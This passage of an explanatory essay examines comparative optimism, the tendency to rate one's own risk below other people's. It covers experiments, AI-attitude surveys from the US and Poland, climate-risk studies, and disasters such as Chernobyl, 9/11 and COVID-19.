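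In experiments with contaminated hospital beds and £5 notes, Harris and colleagues did not find that people lower an estimate because the danger is their own. But Dricu and colleagues point out that people stay optimistic even when offered large rewards for accuracy, so they are probably not just pretending to be confident for the researcher. Motivation may well contribute, but it is no longer the obvious explanation it seemed in 1980.

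### The dispute over good news and bad news

Tali Sharot and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people stay optimistic because they learn more from good news than from bad. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* describes their method, the belief-updating task. A participant estimates her risk of a bad event such as cancer, then sees a figure that is lower (good news) or higher (bad news) than her estimate. She estimates her risk again, and the researchers measure how much her estimate has changed.

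One worker might put her risk of losing her job at 40%, and another might put hers at 20%. Both then learn that the rate for people like them is 30%. The first lowers her estimate by 8 points, to 32%, but the second raises hers by only 2, to 22%, even though both started 10 points from the actual rate. Their average estimate falls from 30% to 27%, so they have become more optimistic after receiving information that should have left their average unchanged. Sharot and colleagues reported this kind of imbalance, and later researchers have reported it for good events too, such as winning a grant.

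Punit Shah and colleagues (2016), including Harris and Hahn, argued that the imbalance was a statistical artifact and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments. One of their objections is that participants see the average risk but revise an estimate of their own. A worker may think the average risk of job loss is 50% but have good reasons to put her own at 10%. She then learns that the average is 30%. This counts as bad news under the method they criticize because 30% is higher than 10%, but it is good news for her because job loss is rarer than she had thought.

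By Bayes' rule, she should lower her estimate from 10% to about 4.5%. She originally put her own odds at 1 to 9 and the average at even odds, so what she knows about herself divides the average odds by nine. With the average at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, her own odds become 3 to 63. If she revises her estimate this way, she is recorded as having ignored bad news. The opposite scoring mistake can happen with a worker who thinks her risk is above average. But if more people place themselves below average than above it, more of the wrongly scored answers will be responses to bad news.

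A researcher can avoid that mistake by asking participants what they think the average is. Even then, accurate people won't always move equally far. Take two workers whose private information divides their odds by four. One had thought the average was 40% and the other 20%, and both learn that it is 30%. The first should lower her own estimate by 4.6 points and the second should raise hers by only 3.8. (If their information had been alarming and multiplied the odds by four, the bad news would have moved them more.)

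Garrett and Sharot had anticipated part of this critique in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014). They accepted that people's prior beliefs could explain a similar imbalance in their estimates for the population, but maintained that the imbalance in estimates for oneself was real and survived different definitions of good news. After the critique, they reported three further tests in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017). They found the bias for both good and bad events, and found that people followed Bayes' rule more closely after good news than after bad. They also called the critics' methods flawed.

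In 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues, again including Harris and Hahn, ran the task with neutral events, which people have no reason to hope for or fear. They still found lopsided updating across three experiments with 300 participants. If that result is right, the method can produce the pattern without any optimism. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, a published reply, reports that the finding did not replicate.

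So the two camps disagree about whether the most informative result exists. Computer simulations are unlikely to settle this. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* tests whether simulated agents with a built-in tilt toward good outcomes reproduce the known findings, but Shah and colleagues had already used simulations to argue that agents without any tilt can produce them. Shah's objection is correct as a point of method, as the example of the worker at 10% shows. It is still unclear how much of the published effect the objection explains, and it would be unwise to base any expectation about AI on the updating task alone.

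### What makes the gap wider or narrower

Perceived control has the most consistent effect. In a third study, Chambers and colleagues had 63 students compare themselves with the average student on 64 events. The students were optimistic about events they could control, such as getting stitches or having a toothache, but not about events they couldn't. Control had the same effect when they rated themselves and the average student separately, whereas how common an event was affected only the direct comparisons. People apparently believe they have more control than others do, and aren't just forgetting about the others when they answer.

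People also seem to like feeling in control. Chambers and Windschitl describe a study in which people said they would prefer a controllable danger with a worse outcome to an uncontrollable one with a milder outcome. Dricu and colleagues mention another study, in which participants made up their own future events instead of working through a list. They imagined a better future for themselves than for other people, but only when the events were controllable.

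People who have experienced a danger usually show a smaller gap between how they rate their own risk and other people's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's 2001 review, as summarised by Morgan, Reidy and Probst in *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* (2019), also found that people are less optimistic when they can't control the event, compare themselves with someone close, or get feedback soon. Morgan and colleagues' own study found an exception to the effect of experience. It compared 38 adults aged 18 to 25 with 40 aged 65 to 87. The younger adults had had more accidents, yet thought themselves safer than their peers from accidents at home, while the older adults thought themselves less safe. The younger adults also felt more in control, which may have outweighed their experience of accidents, but the groups differ in too many ways to prove this.

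How much safer people feel than someone else depends on who the other person is, mostly because they change their estimate of that person's risk. Perloff and Fetzer (1986), in work that Chambers and Windschitl review, found that people felt safer than the average person or the average student, but no safer than a close friend, a sibling or a parent of the same sex. Their estimates of their own risk were the same in each case. When the comparison is with a vague "average person", people can imagine a likely victim. Participants asked about developing a drinking problem, for example, said they had been thinking of friends who were prone to one. This is harder to do when the comparison is with a close friend, and people may also find it upsetting to think of that friend as being in danger.

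More frightening dangers do not seem to widen the gap between how people rate their own risk and other people's. Harris, Griffin and Murray (a different Harris from the critic of this research) combined seven samples with 1,436 people and found at least some comparative optimism in nearly everyone and for nearly every event. Holding other things constant, people were less optimistic about events that seemed more severe, whereas a wish for comfort should, if anything, have made them more optimistic.

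### When shared trouble seems worse for oneself

Egocentrism can also make people think that a change affecting everyone affects them more than others. In Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, 89 students imagined that they wanted to finish in the top half of a class and that the instructor had decided to use an exam meant for graduate students. Everyone would take the same exam, so it couldn't change students' average chance of finishing in the top half. Yet 70 students said it would hurt their chances, 17 said it would make no difference and 2 said it would help. When the instructor added 10 points to everyone's score, 45 thought this would help their chances and 2 thought it would hurt them.

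The effect was just as clear in a real contest. Windschitl and colleagues had 50 students prepare to play a trivia game in pairs and estimate their chances of winning each of 30 categories. Someone has to win each category, so the estimates should average 50%. Those who answered in percentages gave themselves a 63% chance in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and a 19% chance in hard ones, such as the history of Mesopotamia. All 50 students were more confident about the easy categories. They apparently overlooked that their opponent probably knew little about Mesopotamia either.

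Results outside the laboratory are more mixed. Hoorens, Scambler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, surveyed 8,696 Dutch speakers, nearly all in Belgium, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. They expected people to say that the restrictions affected them more than others of their age and gender. Most age groups said they were affected less, and only those under 25 said they were affected more. Lockdown being harder on the young doesn't fully explain this, because they were comparing themselves with other young people.

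Egocentrism could account for both answers. If people judge mainly by how hard they themselves find the restrictions, those who find them bearable will say "less than average" and those who find them miserable will say "more than average", even if everyone in their age group feels the same. This explanation is a guess based on the pattern of answers. The survey may also have missed the people who were coping worst, because participation was voluntary.

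### Predictions for harms from AI

None of these studies asked about AI, but they suggest some predictions. The first is that the self-other gap for job loss should be wider among workers who think skill protects them than among those who think the decision is out of their hands. The accountant should feel safer than her colleagues if she imagines her firm keeping whoever uses AI best, but about as exposed as they are if she imagines it closing the whole department. This difference should appear whether workers rate themselves and others separately or compare the two directly, since control affected both kinds of rating. It wouldn't show that the accountant is wrong to feel safer, because skill may really protect her.

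Workers asked to compare their own risk of losing a job to AI with other people's should also be more optimistic about the next year than about the next twenty, because such a loss will seem rarer over one year. If egocentrism explains this difference, much of it should disappear when a researcher asks for two separate percentages, one for the worker's own risk and one for other people's.

For epistemic harm, the gap between people's ratings of their own risk and of others' should be wide when the question is about falling for a deception and narrower when it is about encountering one. Avoiding being fooled feels like a matter of one's own judgment, and people who have been fooled without noticing have no experience to make them cautious. Encountering misleading material may seem common and hard to avoid. In both cases, the gap should be smaller when people compare themselves with a close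 friend.

When people rate their own risk from human extinction and other people's risk separately, the two ratings should be almost the same, because everyone shares the outcome and no personal skill offers protection. Even things people do to prevent extinction, such as supporting stricter rules, would protect others as much as themselves. Hatfield and Job (2001), in *Optimism bias about environmental degradation*, suggest that thinking about one's own precautions may not produce optimism when other people benefit from them too. People asked to compare their risk directly with the average person's might still answer "less likely than average", because extinction seems unlikely and they base the answer on their own chances. Such answers wouldn't be good evidence that people expect to outlive everyone else.

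Competition for the remaining jobs should make people pessimistic about their own chances. If AI made accounting jobs scarce, each accountant would notice how hard it had become for her to find one and give less thought to the other applicants, who face the same shortage. That would fit the students in the first section who thought themselves less likely than average to be fired but more likely to end up in a job they didn't want. An AI assistant available to every applicant should instead leave most of them thinking it had improved their own chances of beating the others.

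## Why AI looks more dangerous for society than for oneself

Pollsters seldom ask people how their risk from AI compares with a colleague's or a neighbour's. They more often measure the self-society gap, by asking what AI will do to society and then what it will do to the respondent. In two recent American surveys, more people were worried for society than for themselves.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults that ran in February 2026. Respondents said what they thought AI's impact would be over the next 20 years:

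| Impact on | Negative | Positive | Equally negative and positive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| Respondents personally | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

People were nine percentage points more likely to expect a negative impact from AI on society than on themselves. They were also more hopeful about the impact on themselves, by seven points, and more often unsure of it. This uncertainty explains little of the gap in negative answers, since 46% of those who gave an opinion expected a negative impact on society and 38% expected one on themselves.

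Totals like these don't show how many people answered the two questions differently. At least 9% of the sample expected harm to society but not to themselves, and the share could be as high as 40%.

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a smaller survey in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the US in October 2025 how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. For society, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern, compared with 35% for their own lives. Of the respondents, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, only 2.4% (about ten people) were more concerned for themselves, and the other 54% gave the same answer to both questions.

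When people's answers differ, they nearly always differ in the same direction, but not by much. The average gap was 0.52 on a scale that Travis M. gives as 0 to 5. If all the differing answers had been one step apart, the average would have been about 0.41 (0.43 − 0.024). The actual figure is only slightly higher, so most of the 43% must have been one step apart, and few people see AI as a disaster for the country that wouldn't affect them.

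### News about everyone and experience of one's own life

One possible reason for the gap is that people learn about the two risks in different ways. In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed the impersonal impact hypothesis, which says that news reports might change what people believe about society, such as how common or important a problem is, without changing what they believe about their own risk. This could explain why some researchers had found that news reports changed people's sense of risk and others had found that they didn't. Tyler and Cook tested the hypothesis in three studies and found that people's judgments about society and about themselves were distinct, and that media reports mainly influenced the judgments about society.

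*The Influence of Communication on College Students' Self–Other Risk Perceptions of COVID-19*, which compares China and the United States, offers an explanation. News about an epidemic consists largely of national figures, such as total cases and deaths. These figures help people judge how common infection is, but may not make them feel more at risk personally. People base their sense of personal risk on their own experience and on conversations about things that concern them directly.

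An accountant who reads that AI has replaced thousands of office workers learns about the economy, but not about her own firm. She learns about the firm from her manager, her clients and whether vacant posts are filled. If none of these give her cause for alarm, the news may make her much more worried about the country but only slightly more worried about herself.

This can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose she believes that 10% of accountants will lose their jobs and that, given what she knows about her own position, her odds of losing hers are a third of the odds for accountants in general. Her own risk is then about 3.6%. If a convincing report raises her estimate for accountants in general to 30%, Bayes' rule puts her own risk at 12.5%. Her estimate for the profession has risen by 20 points and her estimate for herself by about 9.

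However, the same reasoning should make some of her colleagues more worried for themselves than for the profession. If an accountant's circumstances triple the odds, the report should raise her estimate of her own risk from 25% to about 56%, an increase of 31 points. Not everyone can have a safer job than average, so if reports hardly change anyone's estimate of their own risk, good private reasons can't be the whole explanation.

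Researchers disagree about how much media reports influence people's beliefs about risk. Lennart Sjöberg's *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) reviewed several explanations of how people perceive risk and concluded that nobody had clearly shown media content to be a cause. According to a press release from the Technical University of Munich, the psychologist Thorsten Pachur examined three studies of whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death, which the media cover heavily, and underestimate undramatic ones. People's errors did not depend on how dramatic the cause was in the two more recent studies or in all three combined. Deaths among people they knew mattered more to their estimates.

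Pachur argues that distorted media coverage doesn't necessarily distort people's perception of risk, though he does not deny that the media can influence it. His result makes the division between news and experience less clear, because people apparently use deaths in their own social circle to judge how common a cause of death is in general. Someone with two friends who have lost work to AI may therefore become more pessimistic about the whole country, whatever the newspapers report.

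Tyler (1984), in *Assessing the Risk of Crime Victimization*, argued that people should combine their own experience with what they learn about other people's. Someone who relies only on direct experience learns that a neighbourhood is dangerous by being robbed there, so it makes sense to also use what friends and the media report. The same applies to AI harms that few people have experienced yet.

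The type of media may matter too. *Exploring How Media Influence Preventive Behavior and Excessive Preventive Intention*, a study of the pandemic in China, contrasts the impersonal impact hypothesis with the rival hypothesis that different kinds of media have different effects. The rival hypothesis seems plausible for AI. A video of a woman describing how a cloned voice persuaded her to send money is more like a conversation with a friend than like a table of fraud statistics, and it may affect viewers' sense of their own risk in a way that the table wouldn't.

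News can also change how people interpret their own experience. *Contextualizing Personal Experience* used a national survey and data on news coverage from the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, and found that exposure to news about unemployment appeared to strengthen the influence of personal experience on political opinions. A worker who loses her job may blame herself or her employer until she reads that the same thing is happening across the country. So media reports may do little to make people feel at risk, but still help those who have been harmed see their trouble as part of a larger problem.

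The contrast between news and experience might explain some of Pew's results. Many Americans know AI mainly as a chatbot that answers questions or helps with their work. In the same survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, while 28% said chatbots made them better informed and 5% said less informed. People who mostly encounter AI as a chatbot and read about its dangers in the news would probably feel more hopeful about themselves than about society.

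The differences between age groups don't fit this explanation well. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), so they have more experience of a useful AI product. Yet younger people are more worried about themselves:

| Age | Negative for society | Negative for themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 37% | 11 points |
| 30–49 | 39% | 30% | 9 points |
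| 50 and over | 37% | 28% | 9 points |

Younger adults also have more years of work ahead, which may outweigh any reassurance they get from using chatbots. If working years mattered much, the oldest group, many of whom will have retired within 20 years, should have had the widest gap between the danger they saw for society and for themselves. Their gap was no wider than the middle group's, so neither the usefulness of chatbots nor the number of working years left seems to explain much by itself.

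### Personal risk and general risk

Sjöberg spent much of his career on a similar distinction, between personal risk (people's ratings of the danger to themselves) and general risk (their ratings of the danger to others). His colleague Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg observed in *Risk* (1991) that people usually consider the general risk much larger. But the difference varies a great deal between dangers. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) gives smoking as an example of a very large difference and nuclear power as an example of a small one.

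He attributes this variation mainly to perceived control. When people believe that anyone can avoid a danger by being sensible, they expect to be sensible themselves but doubt that others will be. A smoker can decide to stop, and a non-smoker has already decided not to start, but nobody can do much about a reactor accident a hundred kilometres away. In the Times Higher Education article *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, Sjöberg describes a model of how people perceive the risk from nuclear waste. People's attitude to nuclear power, fear of radiation and general sensitivity to risk helped to explain perceived personal and general risk in much the same way.

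Sjöberg expected people to rate the personal and general risks of computers about equally, as they usually had with nuclear power and other technologies. In the spring of 1999, he and his colleagues sent a 25-page questionnaire to a representative sample of the Swedish population, and 65.7% replied. The questions covered dangers such as computer viruses and online credit card fraud. To his surprise, respondents thought these dangers were much greater for others than for themselves, as people did with smoking and heavy drinking.

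His explanation is that people using a computer are active and feel in charge, "however illusory that perception may be". Only 2 or 3% of respondents had had a bad experience with information technology, so few had reason to doubt their control.

But some of these people were probably right. Forty percent of the sample avoided e-mail and the internet altogether. Someone who never shopped online in 1999 could not lose her card number that way, and she might reasonably have rated the risk higher for people who did. Sjöberg allows for this when he writes that people felt able to protect themselves "rightly or wrongly". Other researchers have been less careful. *The Influence of SNS on Policy Support to Mitigate Public Health Crises*, for example, notes that people nearly always rate personal risk below general risk and treats the difference as an optimistic bias that leads them to underestimate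 their own danger, though the difference alone can't show that they do.

In the United States, 51% of adults in the Pew survey did not use chatbots. Avoiding chatbots protects them from some harms, such as coming to rely on one for emotional support, but it doesn't stop an employer from automating their work or a criminal from cloning their voice. Some of AI's dangers are therefore like those of smoking and others like those of nuclear power. Sjöberg's results suggest that the difference between personal and general risk should depend on which kind people have in mind. It should be large for scams, which many people think they would recognize, and small for mass surveillance by a government using AI.

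Sjöberg also noticed that when people are asked to rate a risk without being told who faces it, they seem to rate the risk to people in general. Many questions about AI have this form. If a poll asks how dangerous AI is, a high average probably reflects what people expect for others and doesn't show that they feel in danger themselves.

### What researchers found about climate change

Climate change is also a societal-scale harm with very unequal effects, and researchers have surveyed people about it for much longer than about AI. Magnus Bergquist, Isak Sandlund and Pär Bjälkebring combined 83 studies with more than 70,000 participants from 17 countries. The University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* reports that 65% of participants rated their own risk from climate change as lower than other people's.

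These studies measured a self-other gap, so their answers are easier to compare than Pew's. In 81 of the 83 studies, participants rated their own risk below that of others or below the average, for extreme weather and for climate risks in general. The two exceptions were studies of farmers in China and South Korea who had already suffered the effects of climate change.

The gap was widest when people compared themselves with "general others", such as their fellow citizens or all of humanity. It was also wider in countries with lower overall climate risk, and wider in Europe than in the United States or Asia.

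Bjälkebring suggests that direct experience reduces the effect, which fits the idea that experience shapes people's sense of personal risk. But people who judged their risk correctly would give similar answers. A Swede who thinks climate change threatens humanity more than it threatens him is very likely right, and people in safer countries have more reason to think this than farmers with ruined crops do. The farmers may have learned from experience, or they may have faced more danger than the people they compared themselves with. With only two such studies, it is hard to tell which.

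The comparison with fellow citizens is more suspicious, because people in one country can't all be safer than its average inhabitant. But the 65% figure doesn't prove a mistake, since most people can be safer than average. To show one, a researcher would need to know the size of the differences or where the participants lived.

Bergquist acknowledges that the studies didn't measure actual risk and can't show whether any individual was too optimistic. But the university announced that people "systematically underestimated" climate risks, and Gilliver (2026) repeated the phrase in a Euronews report.

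### From close ones to the whole world

Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland made a similar comparison for AI in their report *To nie mnie zastąpi AI* (roughly, "It's not me that AI will replace"). A representative sample of Poles rated the risk from AI for four increasingly distant targets: "you and your close ones", someone in their city, a citizen of the country, and a person in the world. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports that the perceived risk rose at each step, but does not give the size of the increases.

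Paweł Muniak, a psychologist at the university, interprets the pattern as unrealistic optimism. He suggests that when the future is uncertain, people protect their sense of security by seeing the risk as falling on others. He notes that age, education and professional status made little difference to how people compared themselves with others. Women rated the risk from AI higher than men did, but the pattern across the four targets was the same for both.

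This is a reasonable argument against the idea that people were simply reporting their circumstances. A pensioner has no job to lose and a young translator does, so their comparisons with the average citizen should differ. But the questions were about AI risks in general. The pensioner may feel safer than average from unemployment and less safe from fraud, while the translator may feel the opposite, and these differences could cancel out in a single rating.

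Part of the increase may come from how people read the question. "Someone in your city" can mean a particular resident or at least one resident. Under the second reading, the risk rises with the size of the group. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being harmed, the chance that at least one is harmed is about 5% in a family of five, 63% in a building with 100 residents, and close to 100% in a city. A respondent who reads the question this way should rate the risk higher for her city than for her family, even if she thinks everyone is equally at risk.

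That would not explain why people rated the risk higher for "a person in the world" than for a citizen of Poland, since both phrases suggest an individual. The effect of group size on risk ratings, described earlier, might explain it, and so might a belief that Poland is safer than most countries. Many Europeans could defend such a belief about climate change, but the case is less clear for AI. An office worker in Warsaw seems more likely to have her job automated than a farmer in a poor country with few computers. If people were thinking of job losses, real differences in risk do not easily justify the higher rating for "a person in the world", and Muniak's explanation gains some support.

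The Polish survey also asked about respondents and the people closest to them together. This may not have changed the result much, because people often feel no safer than a close friend. But the results can't separate a wish to feel safe oneself from the tendency to see friends and family as safer than strangers.

### What people may mean by harm to society

People can base their ratings of harm to society on how many people would be harmed, as the accountant did when she judged a 5% risk to be small for her but serious for the country.

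Pew's figures allow a rough check of whether respondents' answers about themselves and about society are compatible. If everyone was right about AI's effect on themselves, AI would harm 31% of adults and benefit 23%. Someone who expected this could reasonably call its impact on society negative, even if she was among the 23%. The personal answers therefore give no reason to think that 40% was too high a share to call the impact negative. If everyone had known the others' answers and considered only how many people AI would harm or benefit, the share might have been higher.

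That calculation ignores how large the gains and losses would be. If AI slightly inconvenienced 31% of people and cured a serious disease in 23%, it would be good for society. Pew combined "somewhat" and "very" answers for both gains and losses, so its published totals can't show whether the gains would outweigh the losses.

Some damage to society also doesn't show up as damage to any particular person. If fake videos changed the result of an election, most voters would go to work the next day as usual. They would have lost something important, but they might not say it had harmed them personally. People in Clearer Thinking's survey were thinking about such harms when they rated 16 possible concerns. Their top three were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, followed by the elimination of jobs. The survey defined misinformation partly as undermining public trust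 and democracy, and authoritarian control as mass surveillance and suppression. Of the top three, only scams mainly concern individual victims.

People can also care about harm that they know won't affect them. A retired teacher may be deeply worried about what AI will do to her grandchildren's education but not about her own. Political scientists call concern for how society fares, as distinct from one's own interests, sociotropic concern. Clearer Thinking asked people how concerned they were for society, so their answers could include this kind of concern. A generous person who judges both risks correctly can therefore report high concern for society and low concern for themselves.

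It may be harder to explain why 54% of the participants were equally concerned for society and for themselves, even though society includes so many more people. They may have answered both questions with their general feeling about AI. Other survey results support this. People who were more concerned about one of the 16 issues tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Someone who dislikes AI may choose "very concerned" whatever the question is about. Equal concern therefore doesn't necessarily show careful judgment, just as a gap doesn't necessarily show bias.

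Finally, when people are asked how AI will affect them personally, they may count benefits they already know about. A translator might expect AI to lower her pay but enjoy using it to plan holidays, and decide that the two balance out. When she thinks about society, she has less reason to count the same benefit to other people. In Pew's survey, a good part of the difference between answers about oneself and answers about society came from people who expected a positive impact on themselves, which fits this explanation.

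A pollster could separate these possibilities by asking respondents to estimate the chance that AI will leave them worse off over the next 20 years, and how many adults out of 100 it will leave worse off in that time. In a representative sample, a difference between the two averages would show an error somewhere, as it did for the accountants. If the averages matched and people still considered AI a greater problem for society, that view would reflect something other than a lower estimate of their own risk.

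### Wordings that change the result

"Risk", "concern" and "impact" mean different things. In *Consequences of perceived risk*, Sjöberg (1999) found that people sometimes rated the risk of trivial dangers as high as that of fatal ones. For instance, they rated the risk of catching a cold at least as high as the risk of getting AIDS. Their ratings depended mostly on how likely the harm was, but how much they wanted the risk reduced depended mostly on how serious the consequences would be.

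People also define risk differently. Dåstol and Drottz-Sjöberg (2000), in *Varied Definitions of Risk Related to Sensation Seeking Trait*, note that those who think of risk as a probability give somewhat lower ratings than those who think of it as a consequence. This could produce a self-society gap if the same person switched between the two. She might rate how terrible mass unemployment would be when asked about society, but how likely she is to lose her job when asked about herself. Both answers could be accurate, but the difference between them would mean very little because one rates severity and the other likelihood.

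Questions about a specific harm can make people sound far more worried for themselves. In Poland, the polling company Pollster surveyed a representative sample of 1,021 adults online in March 2026, according to Eska's *AI zmienia nas szybciej, niż myślimy. Fascynuje, przeraża i… coraz częściej oszukuje*, a news report on the results. Pollster's *Polacy i AI* (2026) found that 79% were afraid someone would use AI to fake their image or voice. Only 52% felt uneasy about the development of AI. Pew's survey contains a similar contrast:

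| Survey | Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | AI will have a negative impact on society | 40% |
| Pew, United States | AI will have a negative impact on me personally | 31% |
| Pew, United States | AI will make my personal information less secure | 71% |
| Pollster, Poland | I feel uneasy about the development of AI | 52% |
| Pollster, Poland | I fear that someone will use AI to fake my image or voice | 79% |

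In both countries, more people expected or feared a particular harm to themselves than took a negative view of AI in general. At least 40% of Pew's respondents must have expected their personal information to become less secure without expecting AI's overall impact on them to be negative (71 − 31 = 40). They may think that the benefits outweigh the loss, or that less secure data won't cause them real trouble. Their answer to the general question is therefore not evidence that they feel unaffected by AI.

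The specific questions also make it easier to imagine oneself as the victim. Most people have a face and a voice that someone could copy, and being careful offers little protection once recordings are online. According to Sjöberg, people should see a smaller difference between personal and general risk when they can't control the danger. The high numbers fit that expectation, but they could also reflect how unpleasant it would be to see oneself in a fake video, rather than how likely people think it is.

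These answers also don't show that people think they are more at risk than others, because neither survey asked the same question about other people. If Pew had asked about the average American's information, even more respondents might have said that AI would make it less secure. The usual gap between perceived risk to oneself and to others would then remain, with both risks rated higher. To find out, a pollster would have to ask respondents about the same harm, over the same period and in the same words, for themselves and for someone else.

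## How people judged their own risk in disasters that threatened everyone

During or soon after several disasters, psychologists have asked people how likely the danger was to reach them and to reach someone else. The answers help show whether people still judge their own risk differently from other people's when a whole population faces the same threat. Soon after a nuclear accident and two earthquakes, people did not feel safer than others, and some felt less safe. People felt much safer than others after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and usually somewhat safer during the first year of COVID-19.

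### Radiation and earthquakes

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 sent a radioactive cloud over Poland. A week after the accident, Dolinski, Gromski and Zawisza asked Polish students to estimate their own chances of various misfortunes and those of an average student of their gender. *Unrealistic Optimism in the Time of Coronavirus Pandemic* (Dolinski, Dolinska and colleagues, 2020) reports that the students thought they were less likely than the average student to have a heart attack, be robbed or be in a train crash, but more likely to get radiation sickness. The researchers called the latter result unrealistic pessimism.

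The same students gave both kinds of answer, so they weren't pessimistic about everything. It is harder to say whether they were wrong about radiation, because a radioactive cloud doesn't cover a country evenly. Students in a badly affected city could have been right to think they were more exposed than the average Polish student. But if they were comparing themselves with classmates who breathed the same air, they were wrong as a group.

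Dolinski and colleagues suggest that the students felt they had no control. The Polish authorities first concealed the explosion and then played down its consequences, and people did not know whether anything would reduce their chance of falling ill. This explanation fits the usual finding that people feel safest from dangers they can control, but the researchers did not test it. *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias* (Izydorczak, Antoniuk and colleagues, 2022) reports that the pessimistic students did much more than the others to protect themselves, for example by staying indoors and drinking Lugol's solution, which contains iodine. This fits the explanation less well, because those students must have thought that the precautions might help.

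Fear is another possible explanation, with some experimental support. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* describes an experiment in which students expected a test for a medical condition. Most thought they were less likely than the average student to have it. But students who believed the condition was serious, and who suddenly learned that their results would arrive within moments, rated their own risk as equal to the average student's. When the researchers controlled for anxiety, the timing of the results no longer mattered. In another study, students about to sit an important exam were pessimistic compared with the average student, while students who had sat it two or three weeks earlier were optimistic. People under a radioactive cloud, waiting to see whether they would fall ill, were in a similar position to the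 students before the exam.

Studies of two earthquakes in California had similar results. Psychologists disagree about what Burger and Palmer found in their study of the first, in 1989. According to Dolinski and colleagues, people felt neither safer nor less safe than others a week after the earthquake. Izydorczak and colleagues say people were pessimistic at first and optimistic again three months later. They also point out that Burger and Palmer asked about natural disasters in general, so some of the returning optimism may have been about floods or storms.

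Marie Helweg-Larsen surveyed students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a week after the 1994 Northridge earthquake near the city, and repeatedly over the next five months. The students never rated their risk from earthquakes below other people's, even though they felt safer than others from other natural disasters, such as floods, throughout that period.

According to Izydorczak and colleagues, she suggested that living through the earthquake had weakened the students' sense of control over that danger. This is plausible, but she began her survey after the earthquake and had no earlier answers to compare with. The students may also have been right, because an earthquake shakes a whole city at once, while the risk of a flood depends on how close someone lives to water.

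### After September 2001

In November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington, Jennifer Lerner, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Respondents estimated the chance of eight events over the next 12 months, for themselves and for the "average American". According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), they put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack at 20% and the average American's at 48%.

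Real differences in exposure do not easily explain this gap of 28 percentage points, because they should cancel out in a representative sample. Fischhoff and his co-authors considered that people might expect unequal risks because terrorists choose some targets over others and some people may be better able to protect themselves. A farmer in Nebraska, for example, could reasonably feel safer than an office worker in Manhattan.

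Private information would also have to be very reassuring to produce such a gap. Someone who believes that 48% of Americans will be affected starts with odds of 48 to 52 of being affected herself. To lower her own risk to 20%, or odds of 20 to 80, she needs evidence about her own situation that divides those odds by nearly four.

Respondents felt safer than others, but they did not feel safe, and they greatly overestimated their own risk. If 20% of Americans had been directly affected within a year, that would have been more than 50 million people. Lerner told the newspaper that people had overwhelmingly overestimated the risk. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd had noticed something similar in studies that compared people's estimates with their actual risk. The gap between how people rated their own risk and other people's seemed to come more from overestimating others' risk than from underestimating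 their own.

Part of the gap could arise because respondents interpreted "directly affected" differently for themselves and for the average American. A respondent might think only of injury or death when she answers for herself, but include grief, cancelled flights and lost jobs when she answers for the average American.

Emotions also influenced people's estimates of risk. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, researchers made some respondents more fearful and others angrier. Fear raised their estimates and anger lowered them, and the emotions people already felt had the same effects. Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that difference. These results help explain why people thought the risk was high, but not why they thought it was so much higher for others, since fear may raise people's estimates for themselves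 and for others equally.

In late 2002, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues returned to a nationally representative sample. In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (2005), they found that people's judgments of risk had changed in ways that matched what they reported experiencing over the year, even though few of them could have known much about what terrorists were planning.

### COVID-19 in four countries

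During the pandemic, researchers could ask the same questions several times as the danger grew. *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* reports three surveys in France, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with more than 12,000 completed questionnaires, nearly four-fifths of them French. People rated their own risk of catching the virus "in the coming weeks" and then estimated how many people out of 100 in their country were at risk. They answered both by choosing one of eight bands, from 0% to over 50%.

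| Survey in 2020 | Own risk lower than others' | Same | Own risk higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–21 February | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| 11–12 March | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 31 March–5 April | 68% | 16% | 16% |

The share of people who rated their own risk lower than others' was highest when the danger was greatest. It dipped in March, mainly because of France, but in Italy it rose with each survey, from 47% to 59% and then 75%. People also became much more worried for themselves. The median estimate was at most 1% for both oneself and others in February, but by the third survey it was between 10 and 20% for oneself and over 50% for others. Official estimates at the time suggested that about 5% of people in France, Italy and Switzerland had caught the virus, and about 15% in the UK.

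The wording makes the later gap hard to interpret, because being "at risk" of catching a virus is different from catching it. Someone who thinks everyone, including herself, has a 15% chance of catching the virus can answer 15% to the first question and say that all 100 people are at risk. She would count as an optimist even though she thinks everyone's risk is equal.

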